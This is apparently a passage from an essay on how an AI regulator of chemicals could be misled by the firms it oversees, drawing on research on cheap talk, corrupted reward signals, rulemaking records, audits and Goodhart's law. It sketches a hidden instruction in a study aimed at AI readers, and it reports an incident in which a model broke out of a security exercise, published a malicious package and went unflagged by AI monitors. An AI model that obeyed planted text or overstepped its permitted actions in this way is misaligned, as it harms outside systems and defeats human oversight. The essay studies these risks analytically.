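The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives the condition for a naive decision-maker more precisely. The parties must be equally well informed and have verifiable evidence of the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that the decision-maker would reach with full information.

A rival solvent maker would meet this condition if its own product were safer and it had the data to prove that the first solvent was less safe. But the first producer may be the only one that knows which impurities its process leaves behind, so the two firms may not be equally well informed. If both solvents drift into neighbouring houses, neither firm wants the steward to learn about it. The neighbours want the steward to know, but they have no measurements. The second exception does not help either, because the steward is trying to serve the whole public, and most of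 the public gives it no information.

A highly capable steward would at least be strategically sophisticated. But Milgrom and Roberts's argument also requires the decision-maker to know which facts matter. A steward that has never heard of solvent vapour drifting next door would not know to ask about it. A government could pay someone to argue against the producers, to provide the opposition that the market lacks.

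### Claims that nobody can check

All these results assume that the steward can verify what a producer tells it, but it can't verify many claims. A producer might say that a lower limit would force it to close a plant, when only its own managers know whether this is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because making them carries no direct penalty and nobody can check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed party in this position in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

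Suppose the right limit for a plant is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 kilograms a day. The producer knows the right limit but always wants 10 kilograms more. If the steward believed precise figures, the producer would inflate them, so only a coarse statement can be credible. In the most informative arrangement the two can sustain, the producer says only whether the right limit is above or below 30 kilograms, and the steward sets a limit of 65 kilograms in the first case and 15 in the second. A producer whose right limit is exactly 30 wants 40, which is midway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. If the producer wanted at least 25 kilograms more than the right limit, its statements would carry no information.

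Some of these limits are wrong by as much as 35 kilograms, but they average 50 kilograms, as they would if the steward knew everything. The public gets worse regulation, but the errors don't consistently favor the producer, so this is ignorance rather than capture. A naive steward that took the producer's figures at face value would be captured, because it would set almost every limit 10 kilograms too high. Intelligence protects the steward here, at least from being pushed in one direction.

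### Learning from corrupted results

So far the steward has judged one application at a time. It might also learn from experience, changing its policy as figures on emissions and illness come in. This is reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, but with a reward from the results of actions rather than from graders. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the reward that the system observes differs from the true one.

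In their model, the system moves between states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a "corruption function" turns the true reward into the reward the system observes. For the steward, a state might be a particular emissions policy. The true reward would be how well the public fares under that policy, and the observed reward would come from the figures that reach the steward. The researchers measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a system collects than one that knew the truth from the start.

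Everitt and colleagues first proved that if any pattern of rewards and any kind of corruption is possible, no way of learning is reliable. Every method's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst method. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which each true reward is subtracted from 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.1, and the corruption is changed so that the system observes exactly the same figures. Since the system can't tell the two worlds apart, it behaves identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. They don't find this surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the figures and the truth.

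Their second negative result is more worrying because it holds even under favourable conditions. They allowed only a limited number of states to be corrupt, made most of the others truly rewarding, and let the system move freely between states. They also considered a system that has the right goal and uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. They could still construct cases in which it loses nearly all the true reward it could have earned. With ten states open to corruption, its long-run regret is 0.9 out of a possible 1. These are worst cases, so the theorem doesn't show how often a real system would fail this badly.

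The system fails because it can learn about a state only by being in that state. If the figures there are inflated, nothing it sees elsewhere will contradict them. The steward could get stuck in the same way with a policy of letting plants report their own emissions and seldom inspecting them. The reported figures might look excellent because they were rarely checked, and the steward would take them as a reason to continue the policy.

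One partial remedy is for the system to optimise less hard, by picking at random from all states whose observed reward is above some threshold instead of choosing the state with the highest. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, and the favourable conditions hold, this keeps average regret to about 0.06 or less. But the guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads, and if 10 per cent of states are corrupt, the same formula allows average regret as high as 0.53.

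A better solution is to give the system separate feedback channels, so that it can learn about a state without being in it. Everitt and colleagues proved that it can then learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from at least one place known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the largest number that could be corrupt. If two places might be corrupt, five are enough, because the three uncorrupted ones will give the same reward and outnumber the others. Once the system has learned the true rewards, its average regret falls toward zero.

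In the solvent example, the five sources might be the plant's own reports, a sensor at the fence, river samples, hospital records and a survey of workers. A single laboratory that was certain to be honest would work just as well.

In practice, *q* is hard to know. Five sources offer little protection if four of them send their samples to the same laboratory, because one fault there could corrupt all four. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without some limit on corruption, a system can't distinguish a world in which every source is honest from one in which they are all wrong in the same way. They also think their limit suits faulty sensors better than mistaken human evaluations. It is even less suited to graders who deliberately bias their marks, since one employer could influence many of them at once.

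## Evidence selected by interested parties

Most of what the chemicals steward reads about the degreasing solvent comes from the producer that wants to sell it. The producer can sway the decision in its favor without falsifying any results. It can cite only the evidence that suits it, withhold some, send far too much, or describe the evidence in terms that help its case.

Suppose scientists have published nine studies of the solvent's effects on the liver, and the application cites only the four that found no damage. This is selection, and a steward that did its own search could find the other five. Omission is harder to correct. If the producer once saw its rats stagger and ended the experiment without publishing it, no search will find that result. A producer that prefers flooding discloses everything, but reports the staggering rats on page 31,000 of a 40,000-page submission. Framing leaves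 the facts visible but influences how the steward interprets them. The application might call swollen livers "adaptive", or give the plant's releases as a tiny share of the national total, which doesn't help anyone judge the air near the plant.

Selection can mislead even a perfect reasoner, as the blunt study did. Wagner's account of US agencies shows that flooding works only partly by tiring officials and using up their time. An AI might not have that weakness, but it could still be vulnerable to the other ways flooding works.

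### How too much information captures an agency

A US agency that wants to limit pollution usually publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. It must consider everything it receives, and anyone affected can challenge the final rule in court. A party that leaves an argument out of its comments may lose the right to raise it in court, so careful lawyers include every argument they can think of, with full documentation.

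Firms face no pressure to keep their submissions to an agency short. Wagner points out that appeal courts limit the length of a brief and even its font size. A firm, however, can send an agency as many pages as it likes and leave all the work of reading them to the agency.

That burden falls on the firm's opponents as well as on the agency. An environmental group has to work out which of several hundred technical pages matter to anyone's health and persuade its donors that a dispute over inspection schedules deserves their money. As the rule becomes more detailed, taking part costs more and achieves less, so thinly funded groups drop out, sometimes halfway through. Wagner writes that a participant doesn't have to convince its opponents and "need only wear them down".

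The agency then faces a record written mostly by the side that is threatening to sue. Deadlines make matters worse because environmental groups often go to court to enforce them, and the quickest way for the agency to finish a rule is to give in to many of industry's complaints.

Wagner's worked example is a rule from the mid-1990s on toxic vapours from storage tanks at large petrochemical plants. The EPA required most tanks to have lids with tight seals, and it had to decide how worn seals would be detected. It could have required continuous monitors at the rim or regular checks with a leak detector. Instead, the final rule has a company employee look at the seal once a year. If the employee finds a leak, the company has 45 days to fix it and can give itself two extensions of 30 days each. The company keeps the inspection records on site and doesn't file them with any regulator.

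The tank rule was part of a package of 223 pages and more than 195,000 words, with over a hundred significant points in dispute. Twenty-two companies and industry associations commented on the tanks, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The EPA never explained why the inspections were so lenient, and its published discussion contains no sign that anyone objected. Wagner can only guess that the opponents couldn't keep up, or that the agency conceded the point to win industry's agreement on others.

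### What the rulemaking records show

A single rule may not be typical. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined all 90 rules in a set the EPA issued on toxic air pollutants. They counted contacts and comments using the agency's indexes. Law students then read the agency's explanation of each final rule and recorded whether each significant change weakened or strengthened the rule.

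The imbalance was greatest before the EPA published a proposal. During drafting, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Once a proposal was open for comment, industry commented on every rule and filed 81 per cent of the comments, while public interest groups commented on 48 per cent of the rules. Of the significant changes that followed, 83 per cent weakened the rule. The EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

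These figures fit Wagner's mechanism but don't isolate it. The researchers couldn't reliably tell large changes from small ones, and they assumed that every weakening change came from industry. Agreement between the students was poor for the rarest category, changes that favoured public interest groups. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to be bargained down. The researchers counted contacts and comments rather than pages, so they couldn't separate the effect of volume from the effect of knowing more.

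Industry often did know more than the EPA. Wagner and colleagues quote an EPA official who said that without industry's early help the agency would write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Some of the changes that weakened rules must have corrected real mistakes. We can't tell from a count of comments whether the rest were capture, because that depends on what the EPA would have decided with fair information.

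In *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Learner (2011), a practising environmental lawyer, agreed with most of Wagner's diagnosis but thought she portrayed agencies as too passive. He argued that an agency's job is to advance the public interest, not just to referee, so it can still act when one side is silent. He also thought outsiders were better placed than she suggested. Company filings that consumer groups once had to fight for were now easy to find online. Good advocates, he said, concentrate on a few decisive points and find business allies, such as the makers of pollution control equipment.

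This advice is sound for a prominent dispute. It would have helped less in the tank case, where an advocate had to realise that an inspection interval was one of the decisive points among more than a hundred. Alliances also require a firm that would gain from a stricter rule, and perhaps no firm would have gained from stricter rules on inspections.

A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason to doubt the mechanism. It covers 2,664 comments from 40 US federal proceedings on AI, excluding very short comments, supplementary attachments and mass campaigns. The researchers used a language model to extract every source cited, then compared types of commenter at equal comment length.

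Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources in their comments to regulators as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This is not what one would expect if firms were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Businesses were not especially prone to citing themselves either. Of the commenters counted, 38 (5 per cent) accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and they included more civil society groups than companies. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

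The study counted citations and didn't measure influence. It held comment length constant and left out attachments, although one would expect a flood of information to show up in long comments and attachments. It also began with the public comments, which come after the stage where Wagner and colleagues found the most lopsided contact. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave that work to them. AI regulation also attracts a great deal of public attention, and Wagner's mechanism is supposed to work best on rules that nobody outside the industry is watching. The finding counts against a simple picture in which business overwhelms every regulator with information, but it is weak evidence about rules that get little outside attention, such as those for storage tanks.

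### Whether an AI could just read everything

Some governments are already using AI for this kind of work. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that US agencies are experimenting with it in rulemaking, and that former federal officials warn courts may overturn the results. Albania's Diella would depend on bids that the bidders write themselves.

An AI steward could do some things that the EPA's staff could not. It could read all 195,000 words of the tank package and assign a separate copy of itself to each disputed point, so it would have less need to concede some of them to meet a deadline. It might also notice without prompting that looking at a seal once a year is a weak safeguard, and so do part of the absent opponents' job. That would greatly weaken Wagner's mechanism and bring the steward close to the active agency that Learner had in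 mind.

The record would still be one-sided. If the people living near the tanks had given up, nobody would have told the steward that the smell was worst on windless summer nights, or that the employee who inspected the seals did it from the ground.

A large number of reports can also mislead a reader who has time to read them all, if the reader mistakes repetition for confirmation. Suppose again that 30 per cent of new substances are safe and that the steward approves a substance once its chance of being safe reaches 50 per cent. Suppose also that a clean study is twice as likely if the substance is safe as if it isn't. One clean study moves the odds of safety from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46 per cent, so the steward rejects the solvent. Three independent clean studies would move them to 24:7, or about 77 per cent. But if three reports describe the same rats under different titles, the chance of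 safety is still 46 per cent, and a steward that took them for separate studies would wrongly approve the solvent. A good steward would check for shared data and would probably find the overlap if the reports disclosed enough about their animals, but otherwise it might miss it.

### What a search brings back

Selection should be easier for an AI to defeat, since it can look up the five studies that the producer left out, but this works only if its search finds them. In October and November 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, requesting sources each time. According to FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), 57 per cent of the answers cited media that FDD classed as state-aligned. Asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, a network of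 sites that recirculates Russian state news. An ordinary Google search for the same question showed no Pravda page in the first 100 results.

FDD's explanation is mostly about access. State outlets publish a great deal and let anyone read it, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block AI systems. FDD also credits Al Jazeera, the outlet it cared most about, with success at "generative engine optimization", writing and arranging material so that AI systems pick it up. That may be true, but a large free archive alone could explain the same result.

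The 57 per cent figure needs caution because FDD is an advocacy organisation and its own experts decided which outlets were state-aligned. Their decision to include Al Jazeera, which others might dispute, accounts for a large share of the total. State-aligned outlets can also report facts correctly. FDD found that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited, so the study shows which sources the systems cited but not how much those sources influenced the answers.

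The same thing could happen with solvents. If the producers put their studies online for free and the independent toxicology journals charged for theirs, a steward that searched the open web would read mostly producers' studies, even though nobody had hidden anything. A government could fix much of this by paying for access to the journals. Producers who wrote their summaries to rank highly in the steward's searches would be harder to deal with, because the clear titles and plain conclusions that raise a summary's ranking also help honest readers.

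A producer might go further and hide a sentence in a study to tell any AI reader to disregard the liver results. This would give the steward an order rather than evidence, and it would work only on a system that confused a document's contents with its own instructions. If anyone found the sentence, the producer would struggle to explain it.

### When someone else describes the situation

Framing is the only one of the four methods that greater reading capacity would not obviously fix. The steward already has all the facts, and the problem is how it interprets them. An accident at Anthropic, which makes Claude, shows how far a supplied description can override the evidence a capable model has.

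*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and when real security scanners examined the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

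Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the same model each piece of output the model had received, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1 per cent of the time. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but something about the context stopped it from doing so.

Anthropic also reran the model from points partway through the incident, changing what it saw. At one of these points, the model admitted that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs when it saw stronger signs of this, up from about 11 per cent. It still went out of bounds in about 45 per cent of runs, much as before. When it saw a line stating explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet, it abandoned its original route for uploading the package, though in 22 per cent of those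 runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The false description was one cause, but the model also seemed to carry on because it had already started. A reminder of the exercise's limits made it stop in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own steps followed the reminder. Anthropic has some doubt that the model's stated belief was entirely genuine, and reports that such biased reasoning has become less common in its newer models.

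No supplier stood to gain from the mistake, so this wasn't capture. A steward reading a licence application also has no target to break into, and might find it easier to change its mind. But the same pattern would suit a producer well. Suppose an application opens by presenting the solvent as a minor variant of one the steward has already approved. By the time the steward reaches the data on swollen livers, it may have written a long draft assessment on that assumption, and it could dismiss each odd result as noise. A second AI that checked its reasoning might not help. When Anthropic tested such monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning persuaded them too that the surroundings were simulated.

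### When documents cost almost nothing

Producing the flood of information Wagner describes required engineers and lawyers, whom industry could afford and neighbourhood groups could not. AI has removed much of that expense for everyone.

AI has begun to change what officials can infer from a large number of public comments. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region voted on fees that would have favoured electric water heaters and furnaces over gas ones. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. The authority's board usually receives fewer than a dozen comments per item. Staff wrote to a small sample of the senders to check, and of the five who answered, three knew nothing about the comments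 sent in their names. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5.

The headline overstates what is known. It isn't clear how the campaign used AI or who paid for it, and five replies are far too few to estimate how many letters were false. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court. A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that Chevron had funded a group fighting a rule on gas water heaters. The group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay.

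For the chemicals steward, the greater danger may be that true letters lose credibility. Reports of headaches from people living near a plant are some of the little evidence that doesn't come from the producer. A thousand such letters used to be a sign that many people had taken the trouble to write. If anyone can generate a thousand in an afternoon, a sensible steward will give all of them less weight, including the true ones. This could benefit a producer even if it sent no fakes.

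Some offices have started to make submissions harder again. *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (TheStory.ie, 2026) reported that an Irish body that hears appeals over access to environmental information stopped taking them by email in 2026. One official had warned that appeals had become so long that staff risked missing the point. People must now use the post or a web form with a word limit. A spokesperson said the office had no evidence of automated appeals, and another official worried about applicants who struggle with technology. Each appeal also costs €50, which might well deter a worried neighbour more than a chemical company.

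Making documents easy to produce does help the weaker side in one way. A residents' group with its own AI could search the producer's 40,000 pages and send a competent reply overnight, so it would be much harder to exhaust. If both sides can read and write without limit, the producer loses the advantage of having more lawyers but keeps the advantage of owning the plant. The residents can question every figure in the application, but neither they nor their AI can sample the air inside the building.

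## Measurements reported by those being overseen

The producer's ownership of the plant matters most after the steward has granted the licence, because the steward then has to find out how much solvent the plant releases, and the producer controls the meter that measures it.

A reported figure can mislead in three ways. First, it can be false, as when a plant releases 40 kilograms of solvent a day and reports 20. Second, it can be true but unrepresentative. If inspectors always come on the first Monday of the month, the plant can run its filters only on those days. Third, it can leave out the harm, as when the steward has an accurate count of the solvent released into the air but the damage comes from solvent seeping into the groundwater.

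False reports and poorly chosen measures need different remedies. An honest auditor would stop false reports, but would keep recording the wrong quantity for as long as the steward asked for it. A poor measure may also be chosen without anyone intending harm. It becomes a means of capture when an interested party has steered the regulator toward it, or has noticed the flaw and said nothing.

### Goodhart's law

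People often group all of this under Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the law and Marilyn Strathern made it widely known.

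*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes a famous collapse of this kind. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When governments accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers changed how they set prices and wages. Inflation rose, but unemployment didn't fall.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish within Goodhart's law. In the regressional kind, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest scores partly selects for errors that happened to raise them. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down at the extremes. For example, few reported leaks may be a sign of good maintenance, but a plant that never reports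 one has probably stopped looking for leaks. In the causal kind, someone acts on a thing that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, such as by ordering plants to keep tidy logbooks because clean plants tend to have them. In the adversarial kind, somebody games the measure on purpose.

How much harm the regressional kind does depends on how common large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, in which *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. Suppose *G* is how clean a plant is, and that *G* and *ξ* both follow a normal bell curve with the same spread. A plant that scores four points above average is then, on average, two points cleaner than average. The score exaggerates the difference, but choosing the top scorers still finds cleaner plants. If huge discrepancies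 are more common than huge differences in cleanliness, the very best scores can come mostly from something like a broken meter, and among the top scorers a higher score can go with a dirtier plant.

Most people use "Goodhart's law" to mean shifted effort, and the adversarial mechanism can be stretched to cover false reporting as well. The law fits the third fault, omission, less well. A count of airborne kilograms left out the groundwater even before anyone put pressure on the measure. Pressure makes the omission worse because it gives the plant a reason to send its solvent down the drain.

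### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

Some of the best evidence on false reporting comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes air and water samples, and reports to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, that tested whether different incentives would make the auditors more truthful.

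Everyone involved already distrusted the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors can't have been taking all the samples at the prices they charged.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For each of the rest, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000. Toward the end, the engineers also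 made surprise visits to some plants under the old system to see how accurate those reports were.

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded it, while the rechecks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors also placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the rechecks found only 19 per cent. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely reported compliance.

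The new arrangements cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an accurate report.

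The researchers introduced all the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They suspect that none would have worked well alone. Without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay the auditor a little extra. Even with rechecks, an auditor who wasn't randomly assigned would still win business by being known as lenient. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors put 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks.

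Plants in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters just for the visit. Some of the gap between audits and rechecks may therefore exist because plants really were cleaner on the day of the audit. This can't explain most of the gap, because the rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues think auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a very low one.

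The plants paid the auditors, not the board, so the board lacked information but wasn't corrupt. It distrusted the audit reports in general and reviewed them mostly as a formality. But it couldn't tell from them which plants were over the limit, so it couldn't act against those plants. A highly intelligent steward with the same reports would have had the same problem.

### Air quality figures from Chinese cities

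In 2012 China's environment ministry announced a different remedy, a network of automatic monitors that send readings directly to the central government and the public. Local authorities had been able to report only the figures from their cleaner days or hours, as *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* explains, and continuous monitoring made this much harder.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the fact that cities switched over on different days. They compared reported levels of PM10, fine particles that people can inhale, just before and just after the switch. There is no reason for the weather, traffic or factory emissions to change suddenly on that day, so a jump in the reported figures is probably due to the reporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed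 higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had missed about a quarter of the pollution.

This is strong evidence that the old figures were too low, but it doesn't show why, since any of invented readings, omitted days or poor instruments could have produced the same jump. The low figures seem to have misled the public too, since people searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch. The suppliers in this case were local governments rather than companies.

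Automation protects a reading from tampering only between the instrument and the ministry. A city could still keep lorries off the streets around its monitors, which would then accurately measure the air there while the rest of the city was no cleaner.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Some reported figures are estimates of the future, which can't be checked with an instrument the way air can. Bank regulators use one such estimate to set how much of a bank's lending must be funded with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that the bank can absorb losses. Under the old rules, ordinary loans to companies all required the same proportion of capital. In 2007 Germany introduced an international standard, Basel II, which let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

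*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose this option. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years two banks lending to the same firm could both estimate its chance of default while only one had its required capital set by its own estimate. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than the others for the same firm in the same year. For a typical borrower, that cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

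The shortfall looks larger when measured using actual default rates, under which these loans would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent. The same banks showed no such bias on loans where their estimates had no effect on capital, so bad luck doesn't explain the shortfall. They also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests that they knew the risks.

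Behn and colleagues stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. Banks didn't lower their risk estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new rules, and the worst underestimates were on new loans. The researchers liken this to Goodhart's law, because the models became worse at measuring risk once capital requirements depended on them. This could happen without anyone lying. A modeller with two defensible formulas might choose the one that saved the bank money, and a loan officer who heard a worrying rumour about a borrower might see no reason to enter it.

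Supervisors did check the models. A bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years before the model could qualify, and had to validate it every year afterwards. But the bias shows up only across many loans. Nobody can prove a single estimate wrong, because a borrower with a 2 per cent chance of default will usually repay whether the bank estimated 2 per cent or 1.

### When an AI receives the figures

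AI is well suited to finding patterns across many loans. Germany's central bank already held the data that Behn and colleagues used, and an AI supervisor could have used it every quarter to compare two banks' estimates for the same firm. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to do well at day-to-day supervision, where data is plentiful, the rules mostly stay fixed and mistakes do little harm. They are much less hopeful about financial crises, which are rare and differ from one another. Checking emissions reports is more like day-to-day supervision.

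The chemicals steward could compare a plant's emissions report with figures that other people collect for other purposes. Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of raw materials a day, sells 900 kilograms of solvent and sends 60 kilograms of waste to an incinerator. That leaves 40 kilograms unaccounted for, so a reported release of 20 looks suspicious. The plant can't easily falsify all these figures at once. If it understated its sales to save tax, for example, the unexplained loss would grow. But the comparison is imprecise, because an error of only 2 per cent in the sales figure would be 18 kilograms, almost enough to explain the 20-kilogram discrepancy.

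The AI could also respond to a suspicious figure the same day, which a yearly audit can't do. But its speed and consistency might also help the plants. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argue that a rational AI with fixed objectives is predictable, and that others can work out those objectives by dealing with it repeatedly. They note that human drivers can gain an advantage over a self-driving car in the same way. Human regulators are partly protected because they can be deliberately vague and because officials differ in their judgment. A steward that answered every report within a minute would give a plant more chances in a month to learn how it responds than a human inspector would in a career.

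The usual defence is to respond at random. Daníelsson and colleagues warn that this would raise awkward legal questions for a public authority, and in the 2019 draft of their paper they went further, saying that duties of transparency and fair play would rule it out. I think those duties do rule out random penalties, since two plants with identical records should get the same fine.

It holds much less for inspections. In Gujarat, everyone knew that engineers would recheck 20 per cent of readings, but not which ones. A steward could likewise publish its rules and inspection rate, and apply the rules identically to everyone, while keeping its visits unpredictable.

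Random visits don't help with gaps in the rules. A firm needs to find only one gap in a system that the regulator has to watch in full. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes private firms' AI systems that produce every report in the required format while looking for ways around the same requirements. For example, regulators cap how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. An AI might find derivatives contracts that amount to borrowing but count differently under the cap, and the bank could use them while reporting only true figures.

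These papers argue from theory and don't test the claim about predictability on data, but the German bank study tests it indirectly. Basel II set capital requirements by a known formula, under which slightly lowering an already low default estimate greatly reduced the capital a bank had to hold. The banks' underestimates were largest for those low-risk borrowers, and banks that were short of capital underestimated more. The Gujarat auditors likewise reported readings just below a published limit. Firms evidently do tailor their reports to rules they can see. But human officials ran both systems, so neither study shows that an AI would be easier to game than they were.

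Behn and colleagues, however, favour simpler and more transparent rules, which are the easiest to predict. They are concerned about the discretion banks had over the number they reported, and a flat rule gives them little room to bias it. But the old flat rules required the same capital for every loan in a category, so banks had an incentive to pick the riskiest loans in it, which paid more. A steward would face the same choice. It could count kilograms of solvent, which is crude and leaves out the harm but is hard to dispute, or ask producers to model the health risk, which invites biased reporting.

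Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that supervisors connect their AI directly to the firms' AI systems and ask how those systems would react to a new rule or a market shock. This might uncover a loophole before anyone used it. But each firm would control the system giving the answers, and could train it to give reassuring ones.

### Sensors at the factory fence

Suppose the government puts its own sensors along the solvent plant's fence. They measure vapour, and a model of the wind uses the readings to estimate the total release. A plant that releases 40 kilograms a day and reports 20 would now risk being caught.

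A plant might still get away with a smaller understatement. The wind model could be wrong by up to 25 per cent at any one plant, so a fair steward would act only when that error couldn't explain the gap between the plant's report and the sensor estimate. If the sensors indicate 40 kilograms, a true release of 32 is still possible, because 32 plus 25 per cent is 40. A plant that knew the tolerance and could see the sensor estimate would report 32 every day.

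The steward could detect this underreporting by looking at all the plants together. Among 200 honest plants, about half the reports should be above the sensor estimates and half below, unless the wind model is wrong in the same direction everywhere. If 180 were below, many plants would be underreporting, but the steward wouldn't know which. Raising everyone's figure by a quarter would punish the honest plants and give them a reason to start underreporting too. Surprise sampling inside a few plants would work better. Comparing the plants only with one another might reveal nothing, because they could all underreport by the same amount without agreeing to. Daníelsson and colleagues cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms, each programmed only to maximise profit, learned to keep prices high together.

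The sensors would catch only some kinds of shifted effort. Because they run all the time, they would catch a plant that used its filters only on inspection days, but they would miss solvent that no longer passed them. The plant could build a taller chimney that carried the vapour over the fence and into the next neighbourhood, or wash the solvent into the river. Danielsson and Uthemann compare financial risk to a balloon that swells in one place when squeezed in another, and solvent could behave the same way. The plant's reported figures and the sensor readings would both fall, and the steward would conclude that its limit was working. River samples would reveal the solvent in the water, but the steward would have to think of taking them.

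The sensors would not show that the steward was measuring the wrong thing. If the solvent damaged hearing through short bursts of vapour when workers opened the tanks, the daily total would not measure the danger. A plant that released its 40 kilograms evenly would have the same total as one that released most of them in ten minutes. Sensors that recorded daily totals would confirm both plants' reports, and the steward would become more confident in a figure that was no use to the workers. Hearing tests would show the damage, but in this country the company doctor keeps the results.

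## Dependence on those who grade the steward

Other people grade the steward's judgments of the producers' solvents and plants. Toxicologists grade its draft assessments during training. Once it is at work, officials, applicants and outside experts may score its decisions. Developers can use these grades to train the system further, which changes how it behaves. A government can also use them to decide whether to keep the system, replace it or switch to another version.

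### A regulator who wants good reviews

Human officials also worry about how others judge their work. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to do a good job but also wants her peers and future employers to think she is competent. A utility company knows whether its costs have fallen, but she has only an imperfect idea. She can be tough and open a review that may cut the company's prices, or be generous and leave prices alone. The company threatens to publicise any tough decision that turns out to be a mistake, but keeps quiet about mistaken generosity. An able regulator has little to fear from this, but a less able one is generous too often because nobody hears about that kind of mistake.

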